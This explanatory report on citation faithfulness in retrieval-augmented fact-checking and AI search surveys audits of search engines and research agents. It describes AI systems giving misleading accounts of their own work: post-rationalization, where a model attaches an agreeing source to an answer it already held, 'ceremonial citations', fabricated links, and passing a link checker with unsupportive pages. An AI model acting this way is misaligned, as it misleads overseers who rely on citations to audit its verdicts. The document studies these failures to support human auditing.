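# Citation faithfulness in retrieval-augmented judgments and its use for human auditing

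## Slow judgments, search, and what a citation claims

A retrieval-augmented AI system is a language model that searches a collection of documents and reads the results before it answers a question. Many such systems attach citations to their answers, each linking a statement to a document that should support it. In automated fact-checking, the answer is a verdict on a claim, usually *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough information*, and the citations present the evidence for that verdict. People can also ask such a system to predict what they, or an expert they trust, would conclude after hours of research, and then read the citations to decide whether to accept the prediction.

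The overseer, who makes that decision, has to rely on a few cited pages, because doing all the research would make the prediction pointless. A cited page may support the sentence beside it without having influenced the verdict. The citations may also all be accurate but omit a page that would have changed the overseer's mind.

### Predicting what someone would conclude

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) set out the prediction problem in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, a joint report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Ought, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. They call a judgment fast if most people can make it easily in roughly 30 seconds or less. A slow judgment may involve long reasoning, research, experiments and discussion with other people, such as a jury's verdict or a doctor's advice after a thorough examination. The distinction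 depends on time and the use of outside information, so quick arithmetic still counts as fast.

Predicting slow judgments is of interest for AI safety because a system could then choose the action a person would approve of after long thought. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides from the same project, Evans suggests five days of thinking as an example. He contrasts this with training on easily collected signals, such as snap reactions or advertising revenue, which track considered approval for a while and then diverge from it.

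Labels for slow judgments take a long time to collect. According to the web page for Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* project, a single slow judgment can take up to five hours of work. At that rate, even a small dataset of a thousand labels would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work by one person. The researchers therefore proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many fast ones, since a person's 30-second guess is often a fair clue to what they will think later.

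They built two tasks to test this. In the first, Fermi estimation, people judged whether one quantity was larger than another, such as whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam was under 371 miles, and could not look anything up. The second used statements by American politicians and journalists that PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, had already rated. Participants gave a probability that each statement was true and could revise it over three successive periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds, with a search engine available throughout. The PolitiFact data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements, or fewer than five judgments per statement across all three periods combined.

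Let *h(q, u, t)* be the probability that user *u* gives to question *q* at stage *t*, where *t* is 0, 1 or 2 for fast, medium and slow. An algorithm produces a forecast *ĥ(q, u, 2)* of the slow judgment, and its score is the average of [*h(q, u, 2)* − *ĥ(q, u, 2)*]² over the question-user pairs held back for testing. A lower score is better, and the score does not depend on whether the statement is true.

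Evans and colleagues give several reasons why the dataset did not work out. Fast and slow judgments were too similar. The median participant answered only five statements, and the researchers could not separate differences between people from noise. With under 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms also learned little from the wording. One of the two best performers was a regression that ignored who was answering and what the question said, and used only the other judgments on the same question. Ought (2018) reported in a progress update that two team members had tried to predict the slow judgments by hand, found it very hard, and did about as well as a simple model. Andreas Stuhlmüller alone had spent about 400 hours on the project for what the organisation considered little scientific gain, and it put further work on hold.

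A more basic difficulty is that six minutes of searching is not very slow. The professional fact-checks behind the Politifact labels could take days and involve interviews. So the project produced a clear statement of the problem and two usable task designs, but no good record of what particular people conclude after serious research.

### Truth, the fact-checker's verdict, and one person's conclusion

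A predictor could target the truth of a claim, a professional fact-checker's verdict on it, or the conclusion one particular person would reach. These targets are easy to confuse, but one of the report's sample statements shows how they differ. In 2010 Mark Zaccaria, a Republican candidate for Congress in Rhode Island, said that his opponent James Langevin had voted to spend "$3 billion for a jet engine no one wants".

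*Zaccaria says Langevin voted to spend $3 billion for a jet engine* (Emery, 2010) is a PolitiFact check of a claim about a proposed second engine for the F-35 fighter. The defense bill Langevin voted on that May contained $485 million to continue developing the engine. The Pentagon estimated that finishing it would cost $2.9 billion, a figure the manufacturers disputed. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and President Obama opposed the project, but 231 House members, including Langevin, voted to keep it. Emery rated the claim Barely True, a label PolitiFact renamed Mostly False the following year.

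Most of those facts are undisputed, but the rating also requires deciding what Zaccaria's words meant. Emery took the $3 billion as a claim about the sum in that one vote, which made it six times too high, and he took "no one" literally. Another voter could do the same research, read the $3 billion as the price of the programme Langevin was backing, dismiss "no one" as campaign talk, and call the statement mostly true. A good prediction of that voter's judgment should therefore differ from PolitiFact's rating. That rating may also be wrong, since Evans and colleagues describe their ground-truth labels as especially slow judgments by an expert, and Evans says that some of them are wrong.

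In the 2018 results on Politifact, a hypothetical "Clairvoyant" model, which was given the ground truth and predicted that everyone would agree with it with full confidence, had a mean squared error of 0.242. Always guessing 50% did better, at 0.137. Much of Clairvoyant's extra error must come from overconfidence, because a second model, which was also given the ground truth but predicted the average probability people gave to true or to false statements, scored 0.112. That beat every real algorithm, the best of which scored 0.123. Ground truth therefore helps to predict people's judgments, as long as the predictor also accounts for how far those judgments fall short of it.

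More research does not reliably close that distance either. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had liberal and conservative crowd workers judge 374 news-like articles. Partisan disagreement shrank when the workers searched for evidence or reviewed links others had found. In one of the research conditions, panels of sixteen or more workers matched a held-out journalist's ratings better than a panel of three journalists did. But in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report from five experiments that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people believe it more. When a search misleads someone in this way, an accurate forecast of their slow judgment would predict a mistaken belief.

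The standard datasets for automated fact-checking record the labels of annotators or professional checkers, not how a particular reader would judge the evidence. Results on these datasets are directly relevant to predicting a fact-checker's judgment, but applying them to a particular person requires assuming that the person would weigh the evidence much as the checker did.

### Information gaps, reasoning gaps and what search can do

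Someone with 30 seconds to judge Zaccaria's statement does not know how much money was in the bill. This is an information gap, where the fast and slow judgments differ because the fast judge lacked a fact. She has also not yet worked out whether a vote for one year's funding is a vote for the whole programme. This is a reasoning gap, and she can't close it by looking up the answer on a web page.

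Of the two 2018 tasks, Evans describes Fermi estimation as pure thinking and calculating, and Politifact as researching and interpreting language. In an earlier pilot with paid online workers, accuracy on Fermi questions rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest. On Politifact it rose only from 56% to 65%, and even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. Their squared error on Politifact tended to increase with time, because people grew confident faster than they grew accurate. The tasks differ in too many ways to prove that thinking improves judgments more than searching does, but access to a search engine was plainly not enough for these participants to judge Politifact statements reliably.

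Search can supply missing information, but it cannot weigh the evidence. If it finds a page where someone else has already done the weighing, such as the published fact-check itself, the system takes the reasoning as well as the facts from that page.

To see where each gap can cause an error, it helps to follow a claim through a working system. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, describe one in detail. In its simplest form it goes like this:

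1. The program uses the claim as a search query. It ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and, separately, by similarity of meaning (comparing numerical representations that a model has learned), then merges the rankings and keeps up to 40 candidates.
2. A second model reorders the candidates, and the program selects at most eight passages, 16,000 characters in total. This is the packet.
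3. A language model reads the claim and the packet. It returns a verdict, the passages it cites, a stance and a confidence for each passage, and a written justification.
4. The program checks that the reply hangs together. A *supported* verdict, for example, needs at least one passage that the model itself marked as supporting. If the check fails, the program substitutes *not enough information*.

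The decisive page can be missing from the collection or from the 40 candidates, or it can be dropped before it reaches the packet. The model can also receive the page and misread it. An overseer who looks only at the verdict and its citations sees none of the discarded passages.

Pavlíček and colleagues ran 293 claims through this system twice. The claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, whose claims derive from Wikipedia, and from AVeriTeC, which collects real-world claims with evidence from the web. In the easier condition, the search collections held only the evidence that human annotators had picked out, and the packet contained a complete set of it for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy was still only 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC. Answering *refuted* every time would have scored 66% on that AVeriTeC sample. More elaborate search procedures used two to nine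 times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain. When the system searched the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

In one failure, a FEVER claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly those contributions, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted. But it then entered *supported* in the verdict field. The program found no passage supporting that verdict, so the final output was *not enough information* instead of *refuted*.

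These figures come from a single model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and the researchers had used the same claims while developing the system. The automatic checks in step 4 also lowered the score on AVeriTeC by six points. A frontier model would presumably misread less, but the basic split also appears in larger models. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) sorted errors by whether the retrieved text contained enough to answer the question. The larger models of that year did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The smaller models often failed even with sufficient text.

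### Four things a citation might establish

The simplest property of a citation is support, which means that the cited source, read on its own, backs the statement attached to it. Anyone can check this by reading, without access to the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this kind of link corroborative and notes that it would hold just as well if a different model had written the same sentence. Audits usually measure support by citation recall (the share of statements that their citations fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that support their statement).

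A contributive link connects a statement to the sources that caused the model to produce it. *ContextCite* (2024) uses the term this way and gives the example of a model that misinterprets a fact in its input and writes something false. A search for corroboration may find nothing, because nothing in the input supports the false statement, but a search for causes would find the passage the model misread.

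Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, put cause and support together. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) On their definition, a citation from a statement *s* to a document *a* is a faithful citation if:

- *a* is among the documents the model retrieved as context,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal impact on *s*.

Their example is the question of Germany's capital. One model reads a document that names Berlin, answers "Berlin" because of it, and cites it. Another model learned the answer in training, looks for a document that agrees, and cites the same one. They call the second case post-rationalization, and they report an experiment in which a commercial model did it often. The two outputs are identical, so a reader can't tell from the text which process produced it. Some earlier work uses "faithfulness" to mean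 only that the cited document supports the answer, so it helps to check how an author uses the word.

Evidence dependence concerns the verdict as a whole. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checker as a function that takes a claim *c* and a set of sentences *S*, and returns a label *l* with a subset of sentences *E* as evidence. If the label depends on the evidence, then running the system again on *S* with *E* removed should make it change or withhold its answer. However, the sentences left in *S* may still settle the claim, in which case a faithful system would keep its verdict. Deng and colleagues note that benchmark annotators usually mark enough evidence to justify a label, but not every sentence that could justify it.

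Completeness, the hardest of the four to establish, means that the cited evidence includes what would count against the verdict as well as what favours it. (Wallat and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" differently, to mean that the citations cover the key points of the answer.) Readers cannot judge completeness from the cited pages alone, because it also depends on pages that may not have been cited.

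Since support is part of the definition of a faithful citation, a citation cannot be faithful without it. Every other combination can come apart, as these imagined cases show:

| What the system did | Support | Faithful citation | Evidence dependence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited every relevant page, but misread them and based its verdict on the misreading | No | No | Yes | Yes |
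| Answered from training, then attached accurate pages from both sides | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Took its statements from accurate pages on both sides, but would return the same verdict without them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read and accurately cited one side only, and would withhold the verdict without those pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### The jet engine, with an invented verdict

Suppose a predictor has to forecast what a careful Rhode Island voter would conclude about Zaccaria's statement after an afternoon of research. The verdict, the three cited documents and the account of how the predictor used them are all invented for illustration; the facts about the engine and the vote follow Emery. The predictor returns *supported*, with three statements and a citation for each:

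- *Langevin voted to spend $3 billion on the engine.* The citation goes to a news report on the May vote. The report gives $485 million as the sum in the bill and mentions $2.9 billion only as the Pentagon's estimate for finishing the engine. The predictor read the report and mixed up the two figures. The source influenced the statement but does not support it.
- *The defense secretary considered the engine unnecessary.* The citation goes to a press conference transcript in which Gates says so. The model already had this from its training and attached the transcript afterwards. Take the transcript away and it would write the same sentence and return the same verdict.
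- *Opposition to the engine ran from the White House to budget watchdogs.* The citation goes to a newspaper editorial, which backs the sentence, and the predictor relied on it to accept that "no one" wanted the engine. Its packet also held the roll call showing 231 votes to keep the engine. It did not cite the roll call.

*Supported* is the wrong answer if the target is PolitiFact's rating, but it might be the right forecast of how a voter who reads campaign claims loosely would judge the claim, even though the citations are bad.

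An overseer who opens all three documents will find the problem with the news report in a minute or two, because the figure in the statement is not the figure for the vote. The transcript and the editorial will both look fine to her. She would have to run the predictor again without the transcript to find the problem with it, and see the rest of the packet or look up the vote herself to find the problem with the editorial.

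## Audits of AI search engines: do the cited pages support the statements?

The overseer in the jet engine case opened three documents and compared each with the sentence that cited it. Auditors make the same comparison for hundreds or thousands of answers from a working product. They need only the answers and the cited pages, so outsiders can test a commercial system without the developer's help.

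### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined both measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, which reports the first large human audit of AI search engines. They treated each sentence of an answer as one statement and set aside the few that made no claim about the outside world, such as a question to the user. All the remaining sentences needed a source, even those that stated something obvious.

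Let *V* be the number of sentences left, and *S* the number whose citations, taken together, fully support them. Then:

citation recall = *S* / *V*

For precision, let *N* be the number of citations in the answer, and *F* the number that fully support their sentence on their own. A citation that backs only part of its sentence usually earns nothing. It counts only if the sentence's citations jointly support the whole sentence and none of them does so alone. If there are *P* citations like that:

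citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

Suppose a search engine gives this answer about the jet engine, with letters for the cited pages:

1. In May 2010 Langevin voted for a defense bill with $485 million for a second F-35 engine (A, B).
2. The Pentagon put the cost of finishing the engine at $2.9 billion, which the manufacturers disputed (C, D).
3. President Obama opposed the engine (E).
4. In the House, 231 members voted to keep it.

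The pages are invented. Page A reports the vote and the sum, while page B describes the F-35 and mentions neither. Page C gives the Pentagon's estimate, and page D says the manufacturers disputed it but doesn't repeat the figure. Page E quotes only Defense Secretary Gates. The last sentence has no citation.

Sentences 1 and 2 pass, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Page A gives full support and pages C and D count as partial support, so precision is (1 + 2)/5, or 60%. Under the rule for partial support, precision can fall even when the evidence improves. If page C also mentioned the manufacturers' objection, it would fully support sentence 2 by itself, page D would no longer count, and precision would fall to 40%.

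An answer needs to do well on both recall and precision. A system could get high recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, or perfect precision by citing one page that supports one sentence and citing nothing else.

Sentences 3 and 4 fail even though they are true. Liu and colleagues stress that they measure whether a reader can check a statement, not whether it is true. A false sentence can also pass if the cited page makes the same mistake.

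### Four search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to the same 1,450 queries. The queries came from twelve sets, which included old Google searches, debate topics written by a language model, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. For another set, the researchers took questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and sent them to the engines as soon as someone posted them so that no engine could copy the replies.

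The judges were 34 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a qualifying test. They rated each answer for fluency and usefulness, then judged its sentences and citations against the cited pages. This took about four minutes for an answer with citations, a short time to read several web pages. One person judged each answer, except in a sample of 250 answers that three people each judged. In that sample, pairs of judges agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgment.

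| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat greatly lowers the average recall, which is 65% for the other three systems. A single number is not enough to describe how well a system cites its sources. For example, nine in ten of Bing Chat's citations supported their sentence, but about four in ten of its sentences lacked full support.

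The judges rated answers as more useful when they came from systems with lower citation precision (a correlation of −0.96, across only four systems). Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this, because systems whose sentences stayed close to the wording of the cited pages also had higher precision. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

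Results also varied by type of question. Average recall was 63% on Google searches with a short factual answer and 44% on the All Souls essay questions. Precision was lowest on the All Souls questions (68%) and the debate topics (70%). Judging a disputed political claim is more like addressing a debate topic than looking up a fact, so the overall averages may overstate how well a system's citations would support its verdicts.

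Neeva closed its search engine later in 2023, Microsoft turned Bing Chat into Copilot, and the companies behind the other two systems have changed the models they use. The results are now mainly useful for showing how much citation support can vary between systems with the same basic design.

### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

AI Overviews are the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, of Washington University in St. Louis, audited them in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (ACM Internet Measurement Conference, October 2026). From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches on topics trending in the United States. About half were on sports, and many queries came up on more than one day.

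Google showed an overview for 7,583 of the searches, or 13.7%. It showed one for 65% of searches phrased as questions and 7.5% of political searches. The median overview cited eight pages.

The researchers checked the overviews with a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. The model first split each overview into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one fact and make sense on their own. It then compared each claim with the text of all the pages cited in that overview and chose one of five labels. The shares below are based on 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

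| Label | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms or by inference | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m., when the pages give that time only for 2025 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024, when one page says 2023 | 1.4% |
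| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when the pages describe a flight around it without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%, the share of claims that the cited pages either contradicted or did not support. These claims were spread across many overviews, so only 41.9% of overviews had every claim supported. In 64 overviews, the cited pages supported none of the claims.

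Two graduate students, one of them the paper's first author, checked Grok's work. For the first step, they read 100 overviews and the 1,379 claims Grok had extracted from them. Only 24 of the claims were faulty, but Grok had missed another 273 facts, or about one in six. In the paper's own example, an overview of the NFL draft names ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as broadcasters, but the extracted list leaves out ESPN.

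For the second step, the students relabelled 100 claims, twenty for each label, and agreed with Grok on 98. They upheld all sixty of the *ambiguous*, *incorrect* and *omitted* labels, so false alarms are probably rare, at least for the page text that Grok was given. The check is much weaker on failures that Grok missed, because the students found one error among only twenty *clear* labels, which is compatible with a true error rate from almost zero to about 25%. Since some 83,000 claims are labelled *clear*, even a modest error rate would mean thousands of wrong labels, although claims that should have been labelled *vague* instead would not change the 11%.

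Other problems make the 11% too high. The researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages, and more than half of the claims marked *incorrect* or *omitted* came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures had also changed by the time the researchers downloaded some of the pages. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims had support, but this category contains only 128 overviews.

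According to WashU's (2026) summary of the study, the researchers treat 11% as an upper limit. That is reasonable for missing and changed pages, but it does not account for facts that Grok failed to extract or unsupported claims that it accepted as supported.

The test was also lenient in that a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, so a reader might have to open all eight to find the one that supports the claim. The result is therefore closer to citation recall than to citation precision, and the study has no figure for how many of the citations were useful.

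Xu and colleagues found little relation between the quality of the sources and whether they supported the claims, so choosing better sources would not solve the problem. The sources supported 93.7% of claims in political overviews, which is above average, but this figure comes from only 162 overviews because Google showed so few.

### Wrong links and unsupported statements

A citation can also fail by leading to the wrong page or to no page. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools for this problem in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). They took excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of twenty publishers, and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the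 original article in the first three results.

The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Across 200 prompts, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. The researchers ran each query once and note that a second run would probably give different answers.

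These are failures to identify a source. The test does not measure how often a cited page supports the statement beside it, because the tools were not asked to make statements about the news. A wrongly attributed page can still support a statement. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, and the copy would support a statement about the events as well as the original does. A link can also lead to the right article but appear beside a sentence that the article does not support.

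One small experiment measured both kinds of failure in the same answers. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes how Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor at the University of Quebec at Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for Quebec's five most important news stories, with a link for each. Of the 839 links he collected, only 311 (37%) led to an actual article. The chatbot's summary matched the article in 142 of those 311 cases (46%). The other 54% of summaries were partly or wholly inaccurate, or plagiarised. An article presumably supports a summary plagiarised from it, so 54% overstates how often the working links failed to support the summaries.

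The largest study of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), combines the two kinds of failure in one score. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked on it with public broadcasters in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put thirty news questions, in fourteen languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written them.

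The journalists judged whether the sources provided by the assistant supported the claims in its response. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of responses. This figure includes responses with no direct link to a source, which made up 42% of Gemini's responses. Gemini's overall rate of significant sourcing problems was 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average falls from 31% to 18%.

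The journalists' notes give examples of both failures. Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini produced plausible links to pages that did not exist. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* described Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, and cited a *Tagesschau* page that did not say so. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the numbers in its answer were in neither of the sources it cited. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references like these "ceremonial citations", because they make an answer look well researched but do not support it.

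Broadcasters have an interest in how these systems use their work, and the EBU wants regulators to act on the results. Hiding the assistants' names helps prevent journalists from favoring one over another, but a journalist could still be strict with all of them. However, project teams at each broadcaster reviewed every problem rated as significant to confirm that the journalist had given evidence for it.

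### Why the results do not form a trend

The headline figures are easy to line up by date:

| Audit | Answers collected | Queries | What counts as a failure | Checker | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | February–March 2023 | Mixed, from factual lookups to exam essays | A sentence that its own citations do not fully support | Crowd workers | 48.5% |
| Columbia Journalism Review | February 2025 | Excerpts from news articles | A response that misidentifies the article | The researchers | Over 60% |
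| EBU | May–June 2025 | Thirty news questions | A response with a significant sourcing problem, including no link | Journalists | 31% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending US searches, about half on sports | A claim that no cited page supports, or on which a page contradicts it or the pages conflict | A language model | 11.0% |

AI search engines have probably improved somewhat, since the systems of 2023 were early products, but we cannot tell by how much from the difference between the reported shares of unsupported statements, which were about half and, three years later, a ninth.

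An audit's failure rate can differ several-fold depending on whether it counts claims, sentences or whole answers. In the AI Overviews data, 11% of claims failed, but 58% of overviews contained at least one failed claim. A sentence-based audit would probably give a rate between the two, because a sentence with three facts fails if its citations don't support one of them, while a claim-based audit would record two passes and one failure.

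Audit results also depend on how support is defined. Liu and colleagues (2023) fail any sentence without a citation, even if a page cited elsewhere in the answer supports it. Xu and colleagues (2026) compare each claim with all the cited pages, wherever the citations appear. In the invented answer about the jet engine, the sentence about the 231 House members has no citation, so it fails the 2023 test. It would pass the 2026 test if page A included the vote count.

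The queries differ in difficulty, and some systems avoid the difficult ones. Google says it shows an overview only when it has high confidence in the response's quality, and the 11% figure excludes searches without an overview. NeevaAI gave no answer to 23% of the queries in 2023. The assistants in the EBU study refused only 0.5% of their questions, so their failure rate covers nearly all of them.

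The checkers also worked under different conditions. Crowd workers had about four minutes per answer, journalists read about subjects they cover professionally, and Grok received the full text of every page the researchers could download. Nobody has applied all three kinds of check to the same answers, so the results of one can't be converted into those of another.

The closest thing to a trend comes from the BBC's results. In its first study, published in February 2025, BBC journalists found a significant problem of some kind in 51% of responses. In the EBU study, the figure for the BBC's share of responses was 37%. But conditions changed between the two studies. The second used free versions of the assistants, and its questions had to be fixed further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which are difficult for assistants. Both figures cover accuracy, context and other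 problems as well as sourcing.

Measuring a trend would require repeating the same test on each new generation of systems. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. A Polish readership research organisation has since repeated the study in Poland. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that its results, presented in January 2026, were close to those from other countries. This suggests that the problems are not confined to particular languages, but it does not show how later models would perform on the same test in the original countries.

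### Support does not show influence

All the support checks described here compare a finished answer with a cited page, so they cannot detect post-rationalization, where the model attaches a page to an answer it already had.

Citation recall and precision are poor measures of whether a document influenced a verdict. In the invented verdict on Langevin's vote, citations supported two of the three statements, so both scores are 67%. An auditor who took support as a sign of influence would be wrong about both the Gates transcript, which counts as a success but had no influence, and the news report, which counts as a failure but did have influence.

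If a sentence repeats the unusual wording of a cited page, the model probably took it from there, though it may have seen the same text in training. Liu and colleagues found a good deal of close paraphrase in 2023. For a short fact, such as a date or the name of a capital, there is often only one natural way to write the sentence, so similar wording doesn't show that the model used the page.

An assistant sometimes hints at where its answer came from. In the EBU study, a Dutch broadcaster asked Gemini whether Türkiye is in the EU and told it to use material from NOS, the Dutch public news service, where possible. Gemini answered without a source and said that such a widely known fact did not need a link to NOS. The study's rules count a missing source as a significant problem. The same answer would have passed if Gemini had attached any NOS article confirming that Türkiye is not a member.

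## Audits of research agents and of tools for medicine and law

A research agent, such as OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research, divides a request into smaller questions, searches many times and writes a long report with citations, while an AI search engine usually runs a few searches and writes a few paragraphs. In *DRACO* (2026), a set of test tasks from the search company Perplexity, research agents took between 4 and 30 minutes per task on average.

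*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in open-source research agents that divides the work among several model calls. A searcher condenses the pages that a search returns, a researcher combines the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator hands out the tasks and assembles the notes into the final report. The model that writes the final version of a sentence may therefore never have received the page that the sentence cites.

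Research agents come closest to imitating a slow judgment, but their reports take a long time to check. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even evaluators with PhD-level knowledge typically need 30 to 60 minutes to review one report thoroughly. Gemini's reports in that study averaged 111 supported citations each.

### Pages that do not exist

A program can detect a dead link by requesting the page, but finding out whether a real page supports the claim requires reading it.

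In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured how often links were dead, using about 23,000 addresses from ten systems' answers to the *DeepResearch Bench* tasks. When an address failed to open, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called the address stale if the archive had a copy, because the page must once have existed, and hallucinated if it had none.

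Depending on the system, between 5.4% and 18.5% of addresses failed to open, and between 3.0% and 13.3% had no archived copy. The rate of hallucinated addresses was 10.7% for the two research agents combined and 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The combined figure for the agents mostly reflects Gemini Deep Research, which supplied almost three quarters of their addresses and had the highest rate of any system, at 13.3%. OpenAI Deep Research had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models.

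The estimates by Rao and colleagues may be too high, so their description of them as lower bounds is doubtful. The archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved counts as hallucinated if it later disappears. The automated test also mistakes some working pages for dead ones. In a related check, the researchers opened 600 addresses with unclear responses in a real browser, and 89% were either live or blocking automated visitors.

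Dead links were fairly easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing addresses and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. The tool tests only whether a page opens, so a model can pass by replacing a dead link with a working link to a page that doesn't support the claim.

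### Pages that do not support the claim

*DeepResearch Bench* has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese, written by people with PhDs or long professional experience. To score citations, a language model extracts each statement and its cited URL from a report and removes duplicates. A program downloads the page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement.

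For task *t*, let *U* be the number of distinct pairs of statement and address, and *S* the number of pairs where the page supports the statement. Then:

citation accuracy = the average of *S* / *U* over all tasks

A report without any such pairs scores zero. The measure is closer to citation precision than to citation recall because it ignores statements without citations. Each report has the same weight, however many citations it contains.

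Du and colleagues collected the reports in April and May 2025. Citation accuracy was 90% for Perplexity Deep Research, 84% for Grok Deeper Search, 81% for Gemini Deep Research and 78% for OpenAI Deep Research. On a sample of 100 pairs, the judging model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 96% of the human *support* labels and 92% of the *not support* labels.

A year later, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) reported much lower figures for newer models in *Cited but Not Verified*. The researchers, from the accounting firm PwC, built a research agent that could run on any of 14 models and tested it on tasks from *DeepResearch Bench* and a second benchmark. They checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of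 citations led to a relevant page, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases.

Research agents did not necessarily get worse between the two studies. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage, including sentences the cited page may not have been meant to support. They also count uncertain cases as failures. Their agent was not one of the commercial products that Du and colleagues tested. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand but don't give an agreement rate.

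Their second experiment is more relevant to slow judgments. They varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. With GPT-5.4, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17%, and with Claude Opus 4.6 from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts when they have to combine many sources. Another possible explanation is that longer research leads to longer passages with one citation at the end, which their scoring method penalises. They tested only two models and give no margins of error. If the pattern holds more widely, a predictor that does more research will produce a report with less reliable citations.

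A report can also do badly by leaving claims uncited. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source research agents. One, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored highest for factuality (58) but under 5 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely tied a claim to a particular source. Du and colleagues' measure of citation accuracy would not penalise such an agent for its uncited claims, as long as each report had a few good citations.

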